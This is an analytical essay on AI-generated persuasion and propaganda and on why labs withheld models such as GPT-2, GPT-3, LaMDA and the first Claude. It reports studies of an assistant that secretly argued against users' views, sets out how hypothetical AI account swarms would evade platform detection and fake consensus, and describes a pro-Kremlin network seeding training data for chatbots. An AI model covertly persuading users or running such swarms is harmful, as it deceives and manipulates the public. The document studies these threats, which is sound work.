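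Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, but special training could matter more. The researchers had the model write at least 12 replies at each turn and built a second program to choose the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, from about 6 points to 9, which matched an older version of GPT-4o.

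Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from this that people with limited computing power could make their own persuasive model, without a large company's safeguards. That would weaken the case for withholding only the most capable models. However, the researchers used a much larger model to choose the small model's replies, a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's API. A propagandist would need an equivalent.

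The researchers had a model check the claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. A model apparently gets a larger share of its facts wrong when it has to produce many of them. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims were therefore more a by-product of these methods than the reason they worked, and a propagandist might do just as well with true facts chosen to mislead.

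These experiments compared a model's messages with no message or with another model's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including experts. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants and used models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

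The AI systems moved opinions by 8.2 points more than the ordinary workers, 5.6 more than the tournament winners and 4.6 more than the debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at each point in their own conversations. This coaching reduced the gap only to 4.1 points.

The gap between the AI and the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54-word replies, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. Its advantage therefore came from supplying more information in the same time. A campaign might supply some of that extra information by hiring more people, but one participant can't usefully talk to five debaters at once.

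The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, in experiments that included petitions.

All these participants had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and other common features and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, one group's assistant secretly argued against the user's view of it. The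 other groups had a normal assistant, and at the end one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary between people), compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

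The secret campaign failed mainly because it had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. If those people were unaffected, the average effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The comparison also somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the secret arguments were weeks old and their effects may have faded.

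A secretly biased assistant differs from a fake news site or a network of false accounts, so the experiment doesn't show that those would fail too. But it shows that multiplying the effect of a conversation by the number of people who use AI can be misleading. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject that would come up often, yet the arguments rarely had a chance to work.

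### What a usable text costs

A propagandist who uses a text generator but wants to check its work pays for generating each text and for a person to review it. Some texts will be unusable, so the cost of the failures has to be added to that of the successes:

cost per usable text = (review cost + generation cost) / share of outputs that are usable

As an invented example, suppose a person charges $5 to write a text and can review one in a sixth of the time, for about $0.83. Generating a text costs $0.01. If a quarter of the outputs are usable, the propagandist has to generate and review four on average to get one, at a cost of about $3.37. If three quarters are usable, the cost falls to $1.12. If fewer than about 17% are usable, getting a usable text from the model costs more than having the person write it.

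This simplifies a model in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023). Musser, a researcher at CSET, considered short social media posts and took the wages and workloads from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda organizations.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Reports on Russian operations |
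| Posts a person writes per hour | 5 to 25 | The same |
| How many times faster reviewing is than writing | 2 to 10 | Studies of programmers using AI |
| Cost of generating a post | $0.0006 to $0.024 | Prices of commercial models, with a margin for propagandists running their own |

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. A post written by a person cost $0.44 on average, much less than the $5 in the example. Using the model saved money once about 25% of its posts were usable, though this threshold ranged from 12% to 51% in most combinations.

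The threshold depends mostly on how fast people review posts. If generation were free, a person who reviews twice as fast as they write would need half the posts to be usable, and one who reviews ten times as fast would need a tenth. The average threshold across that range of speeds is about 20%. Generation costs raise it by four or five percentage points, because even one cent per post matters when a human-written post costs only 44 cents.

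A campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, roughly two thirds of its writing costs, by using a model that was right three quarters of the time. The plausible range was $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimated from Twitter's published data that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each been linked to more than ten million posts by the end of 2021, so campaigns of this size are realistic.

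The earlier experiments suggest roughly how GPT-2 and GPT-3 compared with the threshold. With GPT-2, Kreps and McCain kept three or four of every 20 texts (15% to 20%). A propagandist with the same standards would have roughly broken even in the invented example and lost money on Musser's average figures. The comparison is loose, because the researchers wanted the best few texts and may have passed over others that were good enough. Of the 18 articles Goldstein and colleagues generated with GPT-3, 16 (89%) made the intended point. That share is far above the threshold, though making the intended point is a low standard for "usable". Musser also warns that a model can be reliable enough for posts but not for longer articles.

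A propagandist who doesn't care about quality can skip the review, which cuts the cost of each post from 44 cents to about one. The model is then cheaper almost regardless of how good it is. GPT-2 could already have served such a campaign in 2019, since readers gave its unselected stories an average of nearly 7 out of 10. It would have been better suited to the invented comments that Eric Zelikman worried about in his defence of OpenAI than to carefully planted news stories.

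Musser also calculated how much a company could raise propagandists' costs by keeping a model behind an API and blocking those it detects. If a propagandist had no alternative model, perfect detection would force them back to human writers, which could add between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign. But if anyone could download a model 90% as good, and both models were usable more than half the time, the propagandist would switch to the downloadable one and the added cost would be under $250,000.

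The calculation also suggests that publication matters. Musser uses an estimate that training a model like GPT-3 from scratch would have cost about $4.6 million. Even if the new model never failed, a propagandist would need to produce about 410 million posts before training it became cheaper than spending $600 to adapt a free model that was right 85% of the time. Most propagandists would therefore depend on models that other people had released, and if nobody released a suitable one, few could justify building their own.

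Musser's figures cover only the writing. Running a network of fake accounts and keeping it hidden may cost more than writing the posts. The wage estimates come from a few reports, nearly all about Russia, and nobody had measured how quickly propagandists review machine-written text. On the other hand, Musser's cost model does not account for improvements in quality. Human propagandists often reuse the same wording or make mistakes in a foreign language, which helps investigators find them, and a language model can avoid both. *Generative propaganda* reports evidence that AI tools helped a state-backed disinformation campaign publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

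### What was known in February 2019

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, nobody had tested whether readers would believe the model's articles, and the first Cornell survey began five months later. OpenAI also had no estimate of how much of the output a propagandist could use, although its claim about cheaper disinformation depended on this.

OpenAI was right that people would find GPT-2's text credible. It had less evidence that the text would change their opinions, and the Cornell experiments found little sign that it did. The savings on carefully written propaganda were doubtful. The stronger evidence came from GPT-3, and the evidence on conversation came from models released years after that. These experiments support Jack Clark's worry about GPT-2's successors more than fear of GPT-2 itself.

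A survey like Kreps and McCain's needed only a few hundred online participants and a few weeks. OpenAI could have run one before the announcement and told journalists how many readers believed the articles.

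## What propagandists did once capable models were available

Propagandists now use language models for the misleading articles, impersonation and fake social media posts that OpenAI warned about in 2019. However, most operations that investigators have described reached small audiences. The more successful ones usually spread through a news outlet or popular account that already had an audience.

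### A Russian news site that switched to AI

The clearest evidence of what a language model does for a propagandist comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. It belonged to a Russian influence operation, and its journalists did not exist. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Researchers had already saved a nearly complete record of its articles, which Morgan Wack and three colleagues analysed in *Generative propaganda*.

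The operators used the site to give false stories a respectable-looking source so that other people would repeat them. They spread more than a dozen, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The site's other articles probably served to make it look like a working newspaper.

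Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied these articles word for word, mainly from the partisan US site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using a language model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the change because the operators had left some of the model's notes in the published text. One note named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author. Others described the slant the operators had asked for, such as a cynical tone about NATO. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to decide which to use.

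The researchers compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Publishing had slowed in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

The articles also covered a wider range of subjects. Software estimated what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those shares:

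H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as the text spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Guns and crime came up more often, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before the switch and ten it published after. Both sets substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

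The operators therefore got more articles on more subjects without a measurable loss of quality. But the model had not replaced paid writers, because copying articles already cost almost nothing. It mainly helped by letting the operators use articles that were in Russian or lacked the slant they wanted. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operators changed other things at the same time, and they did not measure whether the extra articles attracted more readers.

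If the note about GPT-3 was accurate, the case also shows a limit of withholding weights. OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights private, yet the operators apparently used the model for more than two months.

### What OpenAI found among its own users

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on people who misuse their models. OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

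These reports have two weaknesses. A company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian group that came back after an earlier exposure and was also making videos with other companies' tools. A company also benefits from reporting that it caught propagandists, which makes it seem vigilant, and that they had little effect, which makes its product seem safe. Sometimes its stake is more direct. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns a debate in which OpenAI takes part, and in another case OpenAI investigated false claims that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. However, outsiders can check some of the findings because the posts and articles were public.

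OpenAI rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A category 1 operation stays on one platform and does not spread. A category 3 operation has reached several communities on several platforms, and a category 4 operation has reached mainstream media. The table covers six operations from OpenAI's 2026 reports, mainly *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

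| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Known output | Observed reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Articles for fake news pages, and comments on them | A target of 20 posts a day for each fake account | A few hundred followers per page; some articles in regional media | 4, low end |
| Russian campaign in sub-Saharan Africa | Commentary and social media posts | 53 articles under the name of a fake scholar | Up to 3,000 followers per page; articles on African news sites | 4, low end |
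| Rybar, a Russian network | Posts and comments in several languages | Batches of comments for many accounts | Between 57 and over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | 3, top end |
| International Burke Institute, a fake think tank | Posts promoting its website | Not known | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | 3, low end |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Reports to the operators' superiors | Little campaign material | News stories in Peru and Poland | 5 |
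| Iranian campaign about the war with the US | Polishing articles and emails to editors | Almost 100 articles under seven fake names | Small and medium-sized news outlets | 4 |

The Rybar case is close to a natural experiment. A user had ChatGPT write seven tweets in response to one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. Differences in the tweets' wording may have mattered a little, but OpenAI concluded that follower count was the more likely explanation for the gap.

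In the Argentine campaign, the operators' fake accounts mostly commented on the operators' own articles, and a typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. The operators did better when they placed articles in real media. OpenAI also observed that, of the 30 operations, those that got material into established outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

AI seems to have helped the Iranian operators do this. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the British outlet Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of their fake authors. Darren Linvill, a Clemson researcher who also worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that a few years earlier such an operation would have struggled to write text that legitimate outlets would accept. But one of the fake authors posted in the community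 section of the US site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without an editor's approval, so the total of almost 100 overstates how many editors the Iranians fooled.

The category 5 operation depended much less on AI-written text. The Russian operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had done so. After a Polish news report about the event, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. The high rating reflects that politician's response and does not measure how many people changed their minds. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They ran a fake research centre as well, but much of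 its published work came from employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

A Chinese case shows how little one company's refusal may achieve. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports described a wider programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on its own computers. The posts that OpenAI could find had almost no audience. None of the YouTube videos had reached ten views, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108.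 The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Many commentators expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI had not had the large effects predicted and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. Both had argued in 2023 that such fears were overblown, so they were assessing their own forecast.

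According to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI.

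According to Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, the advertisements did not sway voters. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often depicted in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. The Republicans lost heavily, but they might have lost by more without the advertisements, so the results don't show that the advertisements had no effect. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see them. Basic questions about the technology's effectiveness remain open, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which summarizes a meeting of researchers held days before the vote.

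The midterms are also a poor test of what OpenAI feared in 2019, because open campaigning with images and video differs from covert text, and voters can usually find out who paid for an advertisement. The spending figures are more useful as evidence of distribution costs, since a campaign can generate a video cheaply but still has to pay to show it to people. By early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 AI advertisements, or about $490,000 each.

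### Whether supply or distribution is the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, had predicted that cheaper production would make little difference, because they thought the amount of misinformation people consume depends mainly on demand. False stories are already free and plentiful online, yet the average internet user sees few of them. A small, very active minority consumes most of them, and these people tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Producing more stories won't create more such people or give anyone more time to read.

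They similarly argued that if most people rarely see misinformation, they won't notice that it has become better written. Journalists can use AI too, and reliable news has a much larger audience. They cited an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misleading content. They also argued that the bottleneck for messages tailored to individuals is the cost of reaching people, which better text does not reduce.

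Much of the later record fits this argument. The Rybar tweets came from the same prompt but had very different audiences. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the International Burke Institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work, so the operators had plenty of text without generating any. The services a Rybar user drafted for potential clients included paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify them. The most ambitious project, at up to $600,000 a year, involved work on the ground in Africa as well as online.

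The argument has gaps, however. Its evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with strong news media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. They also set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could build relationships with people and then mislead them, but later experiments found that conversation was among the most persuasive uses of AI. The point about demand fits false news better than astroturfing, because people don't look for fake comments but see them beneath articles and videos they chose for other reasons.

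The Iranian case suggests that better writing can lower the cost of distribution, because an article good enough for an editor to publish reaches the outlet's audience for free. This is another problem for Simon, Altay and Mercier, who treat the quality of a text and the cost of distributing it as largely separate.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in Science in 2026) that AI could reduce the cost of distribution itself. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Gary Marcus, who doubted the alarm over Claude Mythos, is one of the paper's 22 authors.

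Such a swarm could build its own audience by joining a community, picking up its slang and gaining followers before pushing any message. Its accounts could like one another's posts so that the platform's software recommended those posts to real users. They could test many versions of a message and spread the one that got the best response. Platforms usually catch fake networks because the accounts behave too much alike, so accounts with different styles and schedules would be harder to find. If people saw the same opinion from many apparently independent users, some would adopt it because they thought most others held it.

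Schroeder and colleagues use Russia's Internet Research Agency, which relied on people to run its 2016 campaign, as a comparison. It had 400 staff, and its posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. On Twitter, though, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back such an operation. A sceptic can answer that the campaign reached an enormous audience on Facebook without any clear effect on voters.

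They describe the harms as conditional, and by late 2026 there was little evidence of a working swarm, though some propagandists had begun to automate distribution. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*, accounts behind posts criticizing the US asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Their campaign against data centres "achieved basically nothing", in the words of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*.

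Propagandists may also reach people through other companies' chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues point to Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that repeats the same articles on hundreds of websites with few human visitors. The network seems to target the programs that collect training text for language models. If a model learns the stories and repeats them to its users, the propagandists don't need their own audience.

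### Three explanations for the lack of visible harm after GPT-2

OpenAI monitored forums in 2019 and found no direct misuse of GPT-2, and no large disinformation campaign is publicly known to have used it after the full release that November. This lack of known cases does not show whether the danger was overstated, the delay gave defenders useful time, or propagandists used the model without anyone noticing.

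The first explanation has the most support for GPT-2 itself. Its text was unreliable enough that careful propagandists might have saved nothing by using it, and propagandists with much better models have since had trouble finding readers. Their record is only indirect evidence about 2019, and it includes only the operations that someone caught.

The delay can explain the lack of harm only if someone wanted to misuse the full model between February and November 2019 and could not get anything as good. Defenders must also have used those months to build something that later stopped an attack, or the would-be abusers must have lost interest in the meantime. Researchers did build detectors during the delay, but none is known to have stopped a campaign. The nine-month delay also cannot easily explain the lack of harm in the following years, when anyone could download the model.

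Undetected use is harder to rule out, because the known cases came to light partly through carelessness. DC Weekly's operators published the model's notes. The Russians in Latin America asked ChatGPT to write their reports, which Linvill said helped get them caught. Other operators removed the long dashes they thought would give away AI-written text. A propagandist who ran GPT-2 on a private computer and checked the results would have left far fewer traces. Detection tools also have gaps. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which most popular chatbots could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made them.

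Social media companies could help distinguish between the explanations by letting researchers search archived posts from 2019 to 2022 for text that resembles GPT-2's. Many such posts with few readers would support the first explanation, while many with large audiences would support the third. Very few posts would suggest that propagandists did not want the model or could not use it. The search would work better on whole accounts than on single posts, because detectors are unreliable on short passages.

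Evidence that the delay was useful would have to come from elsewhere. Leaked or seized records might show that a propaganda organization tried to obtain the full model in mid-2019 and gave up. Defenders' records might show that a tool they finished during the delay later exposed an operation.

Researchers could also compare two lists of detected operations to estimate how many go undetected. In a hypothetical example, an AI company finds 40 operations and a social media company, working separately, finds 25, of which 10 are on both lists. The AI company has caught 10 of the social media company's 25, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all operations, the 40 it found imply a total of about 100. The two companies have found 55 different operations, so about 45 remain undetected.

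The method is reliable only if the companies work independently and all operations are equally easy to catch, and neither is quite true. OpenAI began investigating the Russian campaign in Africa after a lead from Meta, and shared leads increase the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low. Careful operators escape both companies, which also lowers the estimate. An AI company can't see operations that run a downloaded model, so counting those would require pairing the social media company's list with one from journalists or academic investigators.

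None of this evidence could show whether OpenAI was sincere in 2019. Even if researchers discovered a huge campaign from 2020 that had used GPT-2, OpenAI could have issued its warning only for publicity and been right by luck. It could also have been honestly mistaken if they found that nobody had ever used the model for propaganda. A delay that helped defenders would have done so whatever OpenAI's motive.

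## Five models held back between 2020 and 2025

In the years after GPT-2, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had language models that they could have released sooner or more widely. The five cases below differ in what the company withheld and how much it told the public. Google showed a chatbot on stage that nobody outside the company could use, while Anthropic did not mention its first chatbot until it was about to sell it.

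| Model | What the company kept back | Main reasons it gave | When the public learned of this | When access widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | The weights, and at first API access for anyone it had not approved | Misuse, running costs and revenue | June 2020 | November 2021, when the API's waiting list ended |
| LaMDA (Google) | All public access | Unsafe and inaccurate answers | May 2021 | August 2022 for small groups, March 2023 for the public |
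| The first Claude (Anthropic) | The model, and the news that it existed | Safety research and fear of starting a race | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Deep research model (OpenAI) | API access | Risk of mass persuasion | February 2025 | June 2025 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | The weights, for about three weeks past the planned date | More safety tests | July 2025 | August 2025 |

### GPT-3: a safeguard that earned money

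GPT-3 was a larger version of GPT-2, with 175 billion weights instead of 1.5 billion. It could do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. For example, if a user typed an English word with its French translation and then a second English word, GPT-3 would often supply the French. OpenAI found that people generally couldn't tell its fake news articles from real ones. The danger OpenAI had described in 2019 had therefore grown, and this time the company published no version of the weights.

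OpenAI initially held GPT-3 back without telling the public. Cameron, the senior employee who had described the GPT-2 decision to Shevlane, said that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out" because OpenAI had delayed the paper. He connected the delay with AGI, not with propaganda. He didn't spell out the worry, but people concerned about AGI often fear that laboratories will build it before anyone knows how to make it safe. GPT-3 showed that making a language model bigger made it much more capable, and a paper about it would encourage other laboratories to build bigger models too. Cameron thought a delay of a few months "doesn't really count". He remembered the delay as tense because a competitor could have published first.

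OpenAI tried not to attract attention when it released the paper in May 2020. Cameron said the responsible choice had seemed to be "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. The paper gave little prominence to samples of GPT-3's writing, the easiest way for outsiders to see what the model could do. OpenAI published no blog post, and the researchers announced the paper themselves on Twitter.

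A company that wanted publicity would hardly have behaved like this. Cameron's account of the delay could be self-serving, but he used a pseudonym when he gave it to an academic, and anyone can read the paper and confirm that it is dull.

The public part of the decision came in June, when OpenAI began selling access through an API. The interviews support two of the reasons it gave, revenue and control over misuse. According to Cameron, the API began in early 2020 as an internal research tool, because staff discovered more about a model when more of them could try it. Then people noticed that it "might be good enough to be like a product". Cameron said that showing OpenAI could make money was good for its relationship with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company the year before. Robin, who worked on the policy team, saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from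 GPT-2". Both accounts are probably accurate, since product and policy staff could want the API for different reasons.

Shevlane describes the API as a way to keep control of a model while people use it. He allows that this may have begun as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus, but he doesn't try to decide which motive came first.

The two aims are difficult to separate because they require the same controls. If anyone can download a model, the company can't charge for it or supervise its use. By default, OpenAI's API showed users only the model's five most likely choices for each next word and limited how much text they could generate. Shevlane presumes OpenAI hid the other choices because a competitor could use them to train a copy. Such a copy would have taken customers from OpenAI and lacked its safeguards.

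OpenAI therefore gave up little by keeping the weights private, so that decision is weak evidence of its motive. How it treated paying customers is better evidence, because it lost a sale each time it turned one away. OpenAI required developers to submit their applications for review before launch, and asked how open-ended and risky each one was. Its guidelines prohibited political uses and programs that posted to social media. Robin told Shevlane that staff sometimes got test accounts from a developer and tried to misuse the product. Yet a company worried only about its reputation might have adopted many of the same rules.

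Supervision caught some misuse but not all. In April 2021, OpenAI's monitoring found that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI had the game's makers add a filter, and players complained that it also flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Robin said the company had anticipated problems with political content but not this case.

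Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, was more successful at avoiding notice. In the summer of 2020, a doctoral student with API access ran Porr's prompts for him, and Porr posted the results as self-help articles for about two weeks before choosing to stop. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers. Porr pointed out to Shevlane that nothing in the text itself was suspicious. The articles were deceptive only because he didn't say that a machine had written them, and OpenAI couldn't see where its customers posted their text.

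OpenAI wanted to avoid attention, but launching GPT-3 as a product attracted it. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted the launch with the company's earlier refusal to release its text generator for fear of misuse. But most of the publicity came from customers. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper appeared, as people with early access posted demonstrations online. Shevlane collected tweets about the model and found that they rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most popular showed it writing working computer code. Restricting access did not prevent publicity, because the people OpenAI admitted had good reason to show others what they could do with GPT-3.

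The restriction on GPT-3 lasted much longer than the one on GPT-2. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that included Connor Leahy, set out to build an open equivalent. Leahy had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, but he now thought researchers needed to study these models before more dangerous ones arrived. Google, which had given him free computing in 2019, couldn't spare enough for a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company, then offered to provide it, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed the hardware. By February 2022, EleutherAI had published a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cameron had expected OpenAI's lead to last "a year, at best", but models of GPT-3's size with downloadable weights, including Meta's OPT-175B, arrived only in 2022.

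Keeping GPT-3's weights private was the right precaution against misuse but not against a race to build AGI, because the paper showed everyone that making a model bigger would work. Leahy said that almost all of the damage from GPT-3 "was done the moment the paper was published". Huawei in China and a South Korean company soon built similar models. Robin told Shevlane that OpenAI discussed the likely effects of its papers, but that the arguments on both sides were abstract and hard to settle. He added that researchers have a career interest in publishing.

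Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel adopted OpenAI's method, selling access to comparable models under similar rules. Shevlane noticed that mentions of AI21 in its own terms of use often linked to OpenAI's charter by mistake. These companies may have shared OpenAI's worries, but OpenAI had also shown them that a private model could be a business.

### LaMDA: caution or fear of embarrassment

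In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, at the company's developer conference. He played conversations in which the model spoke as the planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google did not give the public access to LaMDA, and said it was still working on the model's safety and accuracy. Such demonstrations reveal little because the maker picks the examples. Solaiman makes this point about closed systems in general, and found that Google and its sister company DeepMind kept their systems fully closed more often than other developers did.

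Google had good reason to be concerned about LaMDA, because a chatbot that gives people false medical advice harms them even if no newspaper reports it. In January 2022, Google's researchers published a paper on the model, whose largest version had 137 billion weights. They reported that making the model larger improved its conversation but did much less for safety and factual accuracy. Extra training on human judgements and a tool for looking things up helped with both, but the model still made unsupported claims.

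There is also good evidence that Google feared scandal. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who headed Google's AI research, answered that the company had more reputational risk than a small startup and had to move more conservatively. He also said that such models tend to make things up. His remarks are more credible than a press release because he was speaking to employees, though he was also defending a decision that had begun to look like a mistake.

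Two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted Google to release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that managers refused because the program didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which offered its own chatbots to the public in 2022, ahead of Google.

Publicity is a poor explanation for Google's decision to withhold LaMDA. Google attracted attention by demonstrating the model, and could have attracted more by letting people try it. In June 2022, the engineer Blake Lemoine brought Google a great deal of unwanted publicity by telling the Washington Post that LaMDA was sentient. Google said the evidence did not support his claim, put him on leave and later dismissed him. A company trying to make its model seem mysterious and powerful might have welcomed the story. That August, Google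 began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA through an app limited to a few narrow tasks, such as a conversation restricted to dogs.

Google's later behaviour helps to distinguish concern for safety from fear of scandal. It announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. If Google had feared the spread of text generators, a competitor's release would have removed much of the reason to wait. But that release did not make false or offensive answers from Google's own chatbot any less harmful to its users. Google now had more to lose by waiting, and perhaps less embarrassment to fear, since ChatGPT had accustomed people to chatbots that make mistakes. Google had also had more time to improve the model, but the speed of the launch suggests that competition and reputation mattered a great deal.

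Google's fear of embarrassment was reasonable. Unlike OpenAI, its parent company, Alphabet, was publicly traded, and it lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope.

### The first Claude: a delay nobody heard about

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company first disclosed this in March 2023, in a few lines of a long essay, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The lines were part of a passage about research that Anthropic generally didn't publish, so as not to speed up progress in AI. By then, the company was beginning to offer Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

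Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later gave fuller accounts. Perrigo's profile for Time magazine, *Inside Anthropic*, dates the decision to the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees. Amodei told Perrigo he wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, "but it's not totally clear-cut." In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he added that the company had been unsure of the model's safety and had delayed it by roughly six months.

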